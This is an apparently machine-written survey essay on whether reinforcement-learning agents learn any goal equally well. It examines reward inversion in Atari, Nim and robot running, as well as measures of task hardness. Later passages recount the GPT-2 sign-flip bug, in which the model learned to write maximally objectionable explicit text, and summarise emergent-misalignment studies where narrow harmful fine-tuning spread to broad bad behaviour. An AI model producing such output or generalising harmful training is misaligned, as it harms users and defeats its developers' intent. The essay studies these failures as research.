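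Both methods handle a new reward well only if a weighted sum of their features can approximate it, which Frans and colleagues describe as a shared limitation. This limitation is severe for structureless rewards because, with d features and S states, the best weighted sum captures on average only a fraction d/S of the reward's variation. Twenty-five features, one for each cell, are enough for every possible reward on the grid. In an environment with ten million states, fifty features would capture on average only 0.0005% of a structureless reward's variation.

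The same limitation may explain some of the scores. In AntMaze, both methods scored almost nothing on goals, whose rewards are sharp spikes that a few smooth features can't easily reproduce. But forward-backward representations beat FRE when simulated robots were rewarded for speed, by 64 to 34 for one robot and 51 to 20 for another. They also received 5,120 labelled states for each new reward, while FRE received 32. So a reward can be easy for one method and hard for another, even with the same environment and recordings.

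*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) trains neural networks to serve as the features, with 100 of them in its experiments. The encoder converts a reward function into 100 coefficients, and the paper proves that this conversion is linear. If an unseen reward equals twice one training reward plus three times another, its coefficients are twice the first set plus three times the second. The features are therefore guaranteed to describe a new reward well if it is a weighted sum of rewards they already describe well. In a multi-task version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the method had a 20% higher success rate than other multi-task algorithms.

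A good description of a reward still doesn't guarantee a good policy. If one route yields a reward of 0.50 and another yields 0.51, changing either by 0.02 can reverse which is better. Ingebrand and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the reward can abruptly change the best policy, but expect this to be rare in practice. That seems reasonable for the tasks people usually set, but there is less reason to expect it on a map without structure.

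### Competence at many goals requires a world model

FRE, successor features and forward-backward representations each train one agent on many rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that becomes competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody gave it an explicit world model.

Their goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent has to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and the agent must be able to observe its state fully. Anyone who can query the agent can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

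√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle sequences of 51 subgoals. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.9) but can attempt sequences of 501 subgoals.

The proof uses an agent's choices to estimate how often an action has its intended effect. Suppose someone offers the agent a choice between making the action work at most 60 times in 100 attempts and making it work more than 60 times. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. If they repeat this with other thresholds and the agent's choice changes at around 70, the action works about 70% of the time.

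Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. A second theorem gives an exception, showing that an agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

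The theorem gives some support to the idea that competence does not depend on the goal. Once an agent has an accurate model, a planner can use it to find a good policy for any reward, even one with no structure, without further experience. Richens and colleagues also note that the proof requires competence at only n well-chosen goals, so practice on a small set of simple tasks could in principle teach an agent what it needs for all the others.

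But the theorem assumes the agent is already competent, and doesn't show how much training each goal took. It also shows only that someone could extract a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to plan. So an agent whose choices encode a perfect model could still be unable to act on a new reward.

The theorem also supports Millidge's argument that generality is hard to achieve. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. A specialist can learn much less. For example, an agent that only has to reach the far corner of the grid can learn one route of eight moves and know nothing about most of the other cells.

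## Reversing an objective: why the opposite goal is rarely equally hard

Inverting a reward seems like a good test of whether competence depends on the goal, because it leaves the environment and the smoothness of the reward unchanged. If training made agents equally competent at any goal, an agent should learn the inverted reward about as easily as the original.

For any policy π, inverting the reward r changes the sign of the expected return J:

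J₋ᵣ(π) = −Jᵣ(π), so max J₋ᵣ(π) = −min Jᵣ(π)

The best policy for the inverted reward is therefore the worst one for the original. Inverting the reward reverses the ranking of policies, but training still usually starts from a random policy. For most rewards that people choose, the random policy is much closer to the worst policy than to the best.

The difference in difficulty has no upper limit. Suppose an agent has four actions and 20 steps, and only one of the 4²⁰ possible sequences earns a reward. If the reward is inverted, a random policy fails only about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. Every extra step makes the original task four times harder for random search and the inverted task even easier. Inverting a reward can also make a task harder. If every sequence except one earns a reward, the original task is trivial, but its inverse rewards only that one sequence.

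An agent that has mastered the original reward also can't get the optimal values for the inverted reward by negating the ones it has learned. Inverting the reward negates the value function of a fixed policy, but the optimal value function measures the return when the agent acts optimally from then on, so it gives little information about how low the return could be. On the five-by-five grid with the sparse reward, the best return from the starting cell is 1. Under the inverted reward it is 0, whereas negating the original value would give −1.

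### When the two directions match

The original and inverted rewards are equally learnable if the environment has the right symmetry. For example, an agent in the middle of a long corridor might earn 1 for each step to the right and lose 1 for each step to the left. Swapping the names of the two directions turns the inverted task back into the original. Any algorithm that treats left and right alike will therefore need the same number of training steps, on average, to learn either task.

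If the reward in each cell is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, every reward map is exactly as likely as its inverse. One map may be harder to learn than its inverse, but random maps and their inverses are equally hard on average. The difference in difficulty seen in familiar tasks therefore comes from the rewards people choose. People usually reward something that rarely happens by accident, such as winning a game, so the inverse rewards something that happens nearly all the time.

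### Losing at Atari games

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth until one has 21 points. The agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists standard reference scores for a random policy and a professional human player in 26 Atari games. The table below shows these scores for four of the games, along with the lowest score the rules allow.

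| Game | Random policy | Human | Lowest possible | Left to gain by losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21 | 0.3 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | −100 | About 100 |

A random policy loses at Pong by an average score of 21 to 0.3. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a trained DQN agent won by 18.9 points, an improvement of 39.6 points over the random policy. An agent trained to lose could improve on the random policy by only 0.3 points, and it could do so by keeping its paddle away from the ball. In Freeway, where a chicken tries to cross a busy road, the random policy already gets the lowest possible score. In Breakout, an agent can get the lowest possible score by never launching the ball.

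Boxing is different because the random policy lands about as many punches as it takes, so an agent trained to lose starts about 100 points from its optimum and has to learn how to reach it. Losing is probably still easier than winning, since the agent only has to stay within reach and not hit back.

Losing to these built-in opponents is easy partly because they are playing to win. Self-play removes this help. If researchers invert the reward for winning and the agent plays against a copy of itself, both players try to lose, so each has to overcome the other's efforts to do the same.

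### Nim when the last counter loses

Reversing both players' goals can leave a contest almost unchanged, as it does in Nim. In the reversed game, whoever takes the last counter loses instead of winning. The winning strategy is still to bring the nim-sum to zero, until a player is about to leave only heaps of one. That player should then leave an odd number of heaps instead of an even number.

Suppose the heaps contain 4, 1 and 1 counters. Under the ordinary rule, the winning move is to take all four counters from the largest heap. The opponent takes one of the two that remain and the player takes the other. Under the reversed rule, the winning move is to take three of the four, which leaves three heaps of one. The opponent takes one, the player takes one, and the opponent has to take the last.

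The reversal changes who is winning only if no heap has more than one counter. It changes the winning move only if exactly one heap has two or more. We can count both kinds of position on the boards that Zhou and Riis used:

| Board | Positions | Winner changes | Winning move changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heaps | 3,840 | 32 (0.8%) | 320 (8.3%) |
| Seven heaps | 645,120 | 128 (0.02%) | 2,688 (0.4%) |

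On seven heaps, the two value functions agree in 99.98% of positions. A network that can't learn the nim-sum for one game would presumably fail at the other for the same reason. Zhou and Riis's results are for the ordinary rule, so this is a prediction, but a fairly safe one. The reversal may matter a bit more early in training than the percentages suggest, because it changes only positions at the end of the game, where the agent first learns from wins and losses.

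Nim is unusual in staying easy to analyse when its objective is reversed. It is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves. When the last move wins, any position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap by the Sprague-Grundy theorem, so a player can analyse separate parts of the board and combine the results with a nim-sum. The theorem does not hold when the last move loses, and many impartial games then become much harder to analyse.

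In a game where the last player to move wins, if the board consists of two identical halves, the second player can win by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other half. The same strategy loses when the goal is reversed, because the second player still moves last. In Nim, a player can switch strategy just before the end, but other games may have no point at which switching works.

This is a fact about mathematical solutions, and it doesn't imply that agents would need more training on the reversed games. A network learning from self-play doesn't use the Sprague-Grundy theorem. Nim has one of the neatest solutions of any game, but standard agents still can't learn it on a large board.

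### Running forwards and backwards

Reversing a robot's direction of travel seems to preserve most of the task's difficulty, because a robot that moves its joints at random gets nowhere in either direction. Researchers often test this with Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. It has a head at one end and its front and back legs differ in shape and strength, so running backwards is not a mirror image of running forwards.

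Whether a backward task exactly inverts the forward one depends on the reward formula. *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (2023) rewards a version of the robot for the negative of its forward velocity, which is an exact inversion of the forward-velocity reward. Researchers who use the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of simulated robot tasks, define backward running differently. In *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), for example, the backward tasks reverse the sign of the velocity inside the reward formula, not the sign of the reward itself.

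In the suite's running task, the forward reward grows in proportion to speed up to 10 metres per second, and it never falls below zero. The difference is easiest to see from three speeds:

| Velocity (m/s) | Forward reward | Backward reward | Forward reward × −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the true inverse (last column), a robot that lies still already earns the maximum reward. To train a robot to run backwards, researchers need a new reward, not just the negative of the old one.

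Several kinds of agent have been scored in both directions. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned world model, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) reports its scores with planning and with its fast policy alone. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tests 11 methods that learn from recorded movements without rewards, then receive the rewards of 10,000 states for each new task. The maximum score is 1,000.

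| Agent | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 with planning | 887 | 785 |
| TD-MPC2, policy alone | 450 | 696 |
| Forward-backward representations, mean of three datasets | 241 | 193 |
| Autoencoder features, mean of three datasets | 83 | 263 |
| All zero-shot methods, mean of 31 results | 136 | 162 |

With planning, TD-MPC2 scored 102 points higher running forwards than backwards, but the reported spreads were 139 and 230, so the difference may be noise. Without planning, its policy scored higher backwards, with an even larger spread. Among the zero-shot results, the backward score was higher in 18 of 31 combinations of method and dataset for running, and in 21 for walking, a slower version of the task.

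Neither direction is clearly harder, and the results depend on the method. An agent using autoencoder features (a compressed description of the state that a network learns by reconstructing it) did about three times as well backwards as forwards, while forward-backward representations did better forwards on all three datasets. The exploring agents that recorded the datasets may have moved more in one direction than the other, which complicates the comparison. The scores also show performance after a fixed amount of training, not how many steps each direction needs. Even so, the gap is much smaller than in Pong, where one objective takes long training and its opposite takes almost none.

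### The sign error in GPT-2

The best-known inverted agent was an accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 with PPO to maximise

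R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

where x is the passage, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model moves away from the original and so keeps its text natural. When everything worked, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

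A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, probably because negating the whole formula turns the penalty for unnatural language into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to maximise negative sentiment while staying close to ordinary English.

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only afterwards. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same project, gives the same account.

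The formula for the ideal policy makes this outcome less surprising. Ziegler and colleagues show that, with the correct reward, this policy multiplies the original model's probability of each continuation by e^(r/β). Inverting the reward but not the penalty changes the factor to e^(−r/β). Suppose 1% of the original model's continuations are explicit and have a reward of −5, 20% are gloomy and have a reward of −1, and the rest have a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the explicit continuations get a total weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220. The gloomy ones get 1.5 and the rest get 0.79, so the ideal inverted model would write explicit text 99% of the time.

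In this example, the KL divergence from the original model is only about 4.5 nats (natural-log units), compared with the 10 the researchers allowed in their main sentiment experiments. The model could already write what the inverted reward favoured and only had to do so more often, so it wouldn't have to move very far from ordinary language.

It is harder to say how fluent the real model stayed, because Ziegler and colleagues describe its output as natural language but give no fluency score. When they removed the penalty in a different experiment, the samples consisted largely of repeated words, so the penalty probably accounts for most of whatever fluency the real model kept.

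The incident is weak evidence about learnability. It was a single faulty run, reported without a matched run that had the correct sign and the same data and penalty. "Quickly" could mean that the inverted reward took fewer steps to learn than the original, or only that it took fewer than the researchers expected. The two rewards also required different amounts of skill. Writing a happy continuation that suits the passage takes some attention to the story, whereas the inverted model could ignore the story and produce one kind of text every time.

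### Narrow and broad objectives in newer language models

Researchers have since run more controlled experiments on a related phenomenon, emergent misalignment. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, often starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. The examples fit at least two objectives, behaving badly on this one task and behaving badly in general, so the experiments give some evidence about which is easier to learn.

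Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make training settle on the narrow objective. They varied the learning schedule, looking for runs that fitted the training examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong cases. This suggests that the narrow objective is harder for ordinary fine-tuning to reach, even though that objective fits the examples just as well. However, they tested only one narrow task, and other training methods might succeed.

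The model's internal activations before fine-tuning also predicted how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. So how easily a network learns an objective depends partly on what it learned in earlier training, as seems to have been the case for GPT-2.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) comes closer to comparing opposed objectives, because it trains models to misbehave and then to behave again. At first, a few good examples seemed to undo the misbehaviour almost immediately, which could suggest that good behaviour is far easier to learn than bad. But the effect came largely from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could move models back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

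One superficial difference in the data created most of an apparent asymmetry, which is a useful warning for anyone comparing a reward with its inverse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) takes more precautions, pairing each dataset that causes misalignment with a matched harmless one and measuring capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour. Without such measurements, it is hard to distinguish a model that has become good at bad behaviour from one that has become worse at everything. The paper still describes the reason for the broad effect as contested.

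All three papers study models fine-tuned on examples, so they don't directly measure how many samples an agent needs to learn a reward, but they do show which controls the GPT-2 story lacks.

### What each side can take from an inverted agent

The GPT-2 result gives some support to the view that competence is independent of the goal. The network, its pretraining and the training algorithm were the same for both signs of the reward, and the model's knowledge of English worked well enough for the opposite objective. This fits the results from Dreamer, whose world model learns mostly from observations rather than from the reward. If an agent acquires most of its competence before it is trained on a reward, reversing that reward does not necessarily destroy the competence.

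The post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the GPT-2 incident as a reason to doubt that the worst outcomes from advanced AI are extremely improbable. A sign error is much more dangerous in an agent that stays competent than in one that doesn't. But GPT-2 stayed coherent only because a second sign also flipped, so the incident doesn't show that reversed agents usually remain competent.

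People who think competence depends on the goal can reply that the inverted objective was already well within the model's abilities. An inverted reward is also similar to familiar ones. If a reward is a weighted sum of 50 features, its inverse is a sum of the same features with the signs of the weights reversed. An agent could therefore learn every benchmark reward and every inverse and still fail on a reward function with no structure.

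An agent that learns to lose provides little evidence for either side if a random policy could have lost too. Pong's asymmetry also doesn't count against Yudkowsky's strong thesis, under which the difference in difficulty between winning and losing comes from the goals themselves. Learning to run backwards is better evidence that an agent can still become competent when its objective is reversed, because a robot that moves at random doesn't run in either direction.

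## How to match difficulty between two objectives

A reward and its inverse are rarely equally hard to learn, so a fair comparison between two goals needs another way to match their difficulty. An accurate measure of hardness could work if it didn't require training agents first. Researchers have proposed several hardness measures but designed most of them to compare environments, and some don't depend on the reward.

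### Counting bad policies

Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, propose one of the simplest measures. It is the fraction of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state) whose expected return from the start, V^π(s₀), is no higher than a threshold τ:

BPD_τ = (number of policies with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) / (number of policies)

On the five-by-five grid, the density is 99.9% (65,466/65,536) for the sparse reward with a threshold of 0, and 0.1% for the inverted reward with a threshold of −1. The density therefore depends on the reward and captures the difference between reaching the far corner and avoiding it.

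This measure leaves out the feedback an agent gets while learning, though. The density is also 99.9% for the dense reward if the threshold is just below the best return, even though that reward is much easier to learn. Abel and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their measure.

Calculating the density exactly requires the value of every policy. Even if policies depend only on the agent's cell, the grid has 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) of them. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to solve it in general. A random sample of policies can be used to estimate the density, but the estimate is least useful near 0% or 100%, where many tasks lie. On the grid, a sample of 1,000 policies has about a one in three chance of containing no good ones.

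The threshold is also arbitrary, so Abel and colleagues suggest plotting the density for all thresholds. They do this for an agent that moves left or right along a chain of states and earns 1 for moving right at the far end. The density rose steeply with the threshold when moving left earned 0.05 and all other moves right earned −0.2. It rose much more gradually when moving left earned 0.5 and the other moves right earned 0.

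### Measures that need a full model of the environment

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) surveys measures of difficulty for environments small enough to list every state. It distinguishes the difficulty of visiting the states from the difficulty of working out a good policy from the data.

The diameter measures how hard it is to get around. It is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent takes the best route:

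D = max over s₁ ≠ s₂ of min over π of E[steps from s₁ to s₂ under π]

Computing the diameter requires the transition probabilities but not the reward, so all rewards in the same environment have the same diameter. The diameter therefore can't help match the difficulty of two goals.

Other measures depend on the reward through the optimal value function, so one has to solve the task before measuring its difficulty. One of these, the environmental value norm, is the standard deviation of the next state's optimal value, maximized over all states and actions. It is zero whenever each action has only one possible result in each state, so it is zero for every reward on the grid.

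Sub-optimality gaps are more informative. The gap Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the return an agent loses by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An action with a small gap is hard to tell from the best one, so the hardness measure is the sum of 1/Δ over all actions with a nonzero gap. Over the positions an agent can reach on the grid, the sum is 56 for the sparse reward and 2 for its inverse, which correctly ranks the sparse reward as harder. But the sum is 150 for the dense reward, which is easier to learn than the sparse one. The sparse reward has fewer nonzero gaps because an agent that wastes a move can no longer reach the corner, so all its remaining actions have the same value. The sum also depends on the reward's scale, since multiplying the reward by ten divides the sum by ten.

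Conserva and Rauber define a complete measure of difficulty as one that ranks environments by how many samples a near-optimal learner needs in them, or by how much reward it loses. They present such a measure as a goal for future work, because existing measures either capture only part of the difficulty or are impractical to compute.

### Tabular measures and deep agents

In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) later tested whether such measures predict how well deep agents learn. They introduced Pharos, a software library that can list millions of states and show an agent the same environment as either an image or a vector of numbers. They used two kinds of grid world with fewer than 100 states, and versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout with millions. Within each kind of environment, they varied features such as grid size or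 the number of lanes.

They trained DQN on each version with both types of input, for 50,000 steps in the small environments and 600,000 in the large ones, and averaged the results of five runs. They then fitted linear models to predict the agent's regret (the reward it lost during training by not acting optimally) from the diameter, the sub-optimality gaps and the effective horizon. The models also included the type of environment and input where these varied. R² is the share of the variation in regret that a model accounts for.

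| Tasks in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Image inputs only | 0.3 |
| Vector inputs only | 0.6 |
| Simple grid only | 0.42 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid with hazards) only | 0.96 |
| Freeway only | 0.67 |
| Breakout only | 0.92 |

The overall result is very poor. The higher figures for single environments come from separate models with five fitted parameters each, and in Freeway the only significant predictor was whether the agent saw images or vectors. Input type mattered a lot elsewhere too. DQN did better with images in Freeway and Breakout but better with vectors on the simple grid, although each environment's rewards and rules were the same for both input types.

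This problem partly cancels out when we compare two rewards, because both agents can have the same input. But that input can still suit one goal better than the other. If an agent sees a picture of a numbered grid, "go to the red cell" is probably easier to learn than "go to the cell with a prime number", even if both are equally easy for a planner given the reward map.

### Scoring untrained networks

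In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measure a task's difficulty without training, because any choice of training method would bias the measurement. They give 10,000 small networks random weights and let each play 20 episodes. If a fraction p of the networks solve the task, finding one takes 1/p guesses on average. Over 3% of the simplest networks solved CartPole, so finding one takes about 30 guesses on average.

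These scores depend on the reward, including its sign, and on the type of network.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, reduce the scores to a single number. Policy information capacity, or PIC, is

PIC = H(R) − E[ H(R | θ) ]

where R is the return from an episode, θ is a network's weights, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. PIC is high if different networks get different returns and each network's returns are consistent. Changing the sign of every return leaves these entropies unchanged, so a reward and its inverse always have the same PIC. By this measure, losing at Pong is exactly as hard as winning.

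A second version, POIC, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return and η is a constant chosen to make POIC as large as possible. Furuta and colleagues say that this version tends to favour maximising a reward over minimising it, as a measure of difficulty should. But it doesn't do so on the grid:

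| Measure | What it needs | Depends on the reward? | Sparse reward | Inverted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-policy density | Values of all policies, or a sample | Yes | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Diameter (ignoring resets) | Transition probabilities | No | 8 | 8 |
| Environmental value norm | Transition probabilities, optimal values | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of 1/Δ | Transition probabilities, optimal values | Yes | 56 | 2 |
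| PIC | Returns of many random policies | Yes, but not on its sign | 0.012 bits | 0.012 bits |
| POIC | The same, plus the highest return | Yes | 0.012 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Learning time of random search | Repeated training runs | Yes | 649 episodes | 1 episode |

The PIC and POIC figures are for random deterministic policies, not random networks. When a task has only two possible returns and no randomness, both measures depend only on how evenly the policies split between the two returns. So a task that 0.1% of policies solve gets the same value on each measure as one that 0.1% fail.

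POIC did better on standard benchmarks. Across 12 tasks, Furuta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between POIC and the average performance of many training algorithms. They also tried 16 reward formulas for each of two goal-reaching tasks, which is closer to the matching problem because only the reward changed. Both PIC and POIC correlated positively with PPO's performance after 500,000 steps. So these measures may be useful for comparing different ways of rewarding the same goal, even if they can't be trusted to compare opposite goals.

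### Six tasks for a robot arm

*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested PIC and POIC on tasks with a known order of difficulty. A simulated arm had to reach a random target. The arm had one 1-metre link, one 1.65-metre link, or two links totalling 1.65 metres. A longer arm magnifies errors in the joint angle, and a second joint makes the arm harder to control. The dense reward penalised the squared distance to the target and the effort used, while the sparse reward was −1 for every step spent more than 5 centimetres from the target.

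They checked the expected order by training agents with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. For each type of reward, SAC learned fastest with the short arm and slowest with the two-link arm, and it learned dense rewards faster than sparse ones. They then ran 10,000 untrained networks on each task. Higher values in the table are supposed to mean easier tasks.

| Arm | Reward | PIC | POIC × 1,000 |
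|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | Dense | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| One link, 1.65 m | Dense | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Two links | Dense | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| One link, 1 m | Sparse | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| One link, 1.65 m | Sparse | 0.071 | 1.197 |
| Two links | Sparse | 0.046 | 0.946 |

Both measures ranked the three arms correctly by difficulty for sparse rewards. For dense rewards, PIC ranked them in exactly the wrong order, and POIC ranked the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. POIC also rated the two-link arm as easier with the sparse reward than with the dense one, but SAC could not learn that sparse task until the researchers added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the arm ended up.

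Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random weights cover a fixed region of possible policies, which may contain few good ones, and that the measures don't account for exploration. The way they estimated PIC may also have contributed. They sorted the returns into 100,000 bins but ran each network for only 500 episodes, which can fill at most 500 bins. The estimated entropy for one network therefore can't exceed ln 500 (about 6.2), while the entropy of all the returns together can be as high as ln 100,000 (about 11.5). The estimated PIC, which is the difference between the two, could be as high as 5.3 even if the choice of network didn't affect the return. Sparse returns can take only 51 values, so they largely avoid this problem.

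### When equal scores hide unequal skill

Without a reliable hardness measure, it is tempting to train on both goals and put the results on a common scale. The usual formula sets the random policy at 0 and the best policy at 1:

score = (agent − random) / (best − random)

Suppose one agent trains on a reward and another on its inverse, with these results:

| Policy | Original return | Score | Inverted return | Score |
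|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Best | 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained agent | 90 | 0.80 | −2 | 0.80 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two trained agents look equally competent, but a policy that does nothing gets a perfect score on the inverted task and does worse than random on the original. A program could match the average return of −2 achieved by the agent trained on the inverted task by doing nothing in four episodes out of five and playing randomly in the fifth.

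The choice of zero point also matters. Furuta and colleagues use the lowest return among random policies instead of the average. If returns from random policies in this example range from 0 to 110, the average random return scores 10/110, or 0.09, on the original task and 100/110, or 0.91, on the inverted one. These scores show the asymmetry, and reporting raw returns, the score of a do-nothing policy and the number of training steps would make it clearer.

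### Why matching by learning time is circular

Another approach is to match goals by how long an algorithm takes to learn them. This requires full training runs, but it reflects everything about the reward that affects learning, which is why Nkhumise and colleagues used it as their check. However, matching goals this way can't test whether they are equally learnable.

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 pairs of rewards and keeps only the 50 pairs where DQN takes about the same time to learn both. New DQN agents then perform about equally well on both rewards in each pair. This is no evidence for goal-agnostic competence, because the researcher discarded the 950 pairs that could have counted against it. Keeping only the pairs with very different learning times would bias the result toward the opposite conclusion.

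Using a second algorithm to match difficulty helps only a little if it resembles the first. When Conserva and colleagues repeated their Pharos experiments with PPO, its performance had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's, so goals that match for one will often match for the other. But goals that match for a very different algorithm, such as random search, may be badly mismatched for deep learning. Furuta and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between difficulty for random search and average difficulty for trained algorithms.

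To avoid the circle, researchers need to match goals using facts about the environment, before they know how any deep agent performs.

### Goals that match by symmetry

A symmetry of an environment is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves the starting conditions and transition probabilities unchanged. If the relabelling also turns one reward into another, every policy for the first reward has a counterpart for the second with the same return. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the starting cell swaps up with right, so reaching the top-left corner is exactly as hard as reaching the bottom-right corner, at least for an algorithm that treats the two directions alike.

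The two corner goals make a good control, because any difference in learning time must come from chance or from a bias in the learner. Researchers can also use them to measure how strongly earlier training has fixed an agent on one goal, by training it to reach one corner and then counting the steps it needs to learn to reach the other. But if untrained agents learned both goals equally fast, that would be weak evidence about goals in general, because these two differ only in their labels.

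A harder test would use two rewards that are equivalent for a table but not for a network. The environment could have 10,000 rooms on a 100-by-100 floor plan, each a copy of the five-by-five grid. Every episode starts in the bottom-left corner of a random room and lasts four moves. The agent sees the room's coordinates and its position in the room. The goal is the top-left corner in half the rooms and the bottom-right corner in the others. Each step towards the goal earns 1, and other steps earn 0.

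On a smooth map, neighbouring rooms usually have the same goal. Shuffling the goals among the rooms removes this pattern. All the rooms have the same layout and are equally likely to come up, so the shuffle is a symmetry of the environment. It doesn't change the best return, the bad-policy density or the time a tabular learner needs to learn the goals. A network may do much better on the smooth map because it tends to give similar outputs for nearby coordinates. Random networks would also get more varied scores on the smooth map, so the two maps might differ in PIC. This design avoids a problem with the CartPole experiment on random rewards, where the agent mostly couldn't tell which reward was in force.

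### Curves instead of single pairs

Two goals can look similar in a small environment and very different in a larger one. On a large open grid, compare a goal that is d moves straight up with one that is also d moves away, half of them up and half to the right. If episodes last exactly d moves, random search needs this many episodes on average:

| Distance d | Straight up | Diagonal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
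| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 43 | 6 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 936 | 70 |

The two goals are not well matched in difficulty, because the diagonal goal has many shortest routes and the straight one has only one. A curve over several distances shows this mismatch, but an experiment only at a distance of two would suggest that the goals are fairly well matched.

Conserva and Rauber used curves of this kind to check hardness measures. They gradually changed the number of states or the reliability of the agent's actions, and compared each measure with the regret of an agent tuned for near-optimal learning. In one family of grid worlds, the diameter grew faster than regret as actions became less reliable, but more slowly as the number of states increased. Two tasks with the same diameter could therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

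### Drawing the rewards before training

Even with a good way of matching goals, researchers could pick goals that suit their argument. They can prevent this by publishing a distribution of rewards before training, drawing goals from it at random, and reporting every result. If agents learn all of 60 rewards drawn this way, we can be about 95% confident that they would fail on fewer than 5% of rewards from the same distribution, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046.

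The result applies only to that distribution, so a test of goal-agnostic competence has to include both smooth and structureless maps.

### A test protocol

The environment with many rooms makes it possible to combine these designs in one experiment:

1. Publish the rule for generating maps, the algorithms, the network sizes and the training budget. Set the threshold for success at an average return of 3.8 out of 4. An agent that ignores the room's coordinates can average at most 2.
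2. Draw 20 smooth maps at each of three sizes (100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 rooms), and shuffle each one to make a structureless partner. Tune the algorithms on separate maps of both kinds, then keep the settings fixed.
3. As a control, train agents on a map where every goal is the top-left corner and on its mirror image. The difference in learning time shows how much variation to expect between goals that are equally hard.
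4. Train PPO and DQN agents on all the maps, with several network sizes and several runs for each. Count the steps until an agent reaches the threshold with learning switched off.
5. Divide this count by the number of steps that a simple table needs. A table that records a room's goal on the first visit reaches 3.8 once it has seen 90% of the rooms, which takes about 2.3 episodes per room on either kind of map.

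On large smooth maps, the deep agents will probably need fewer steps than the tabular learner, because they can infer a room's goal from neighbouring rooms. That would refute the claim that all goals take the same amount of training, but it wouldn't be very surprising. On a shuffled map, no learner can determine a room's goal without visiting it, so a fairer measure is the ratio of the deep agent's steps to the tabular learner's.

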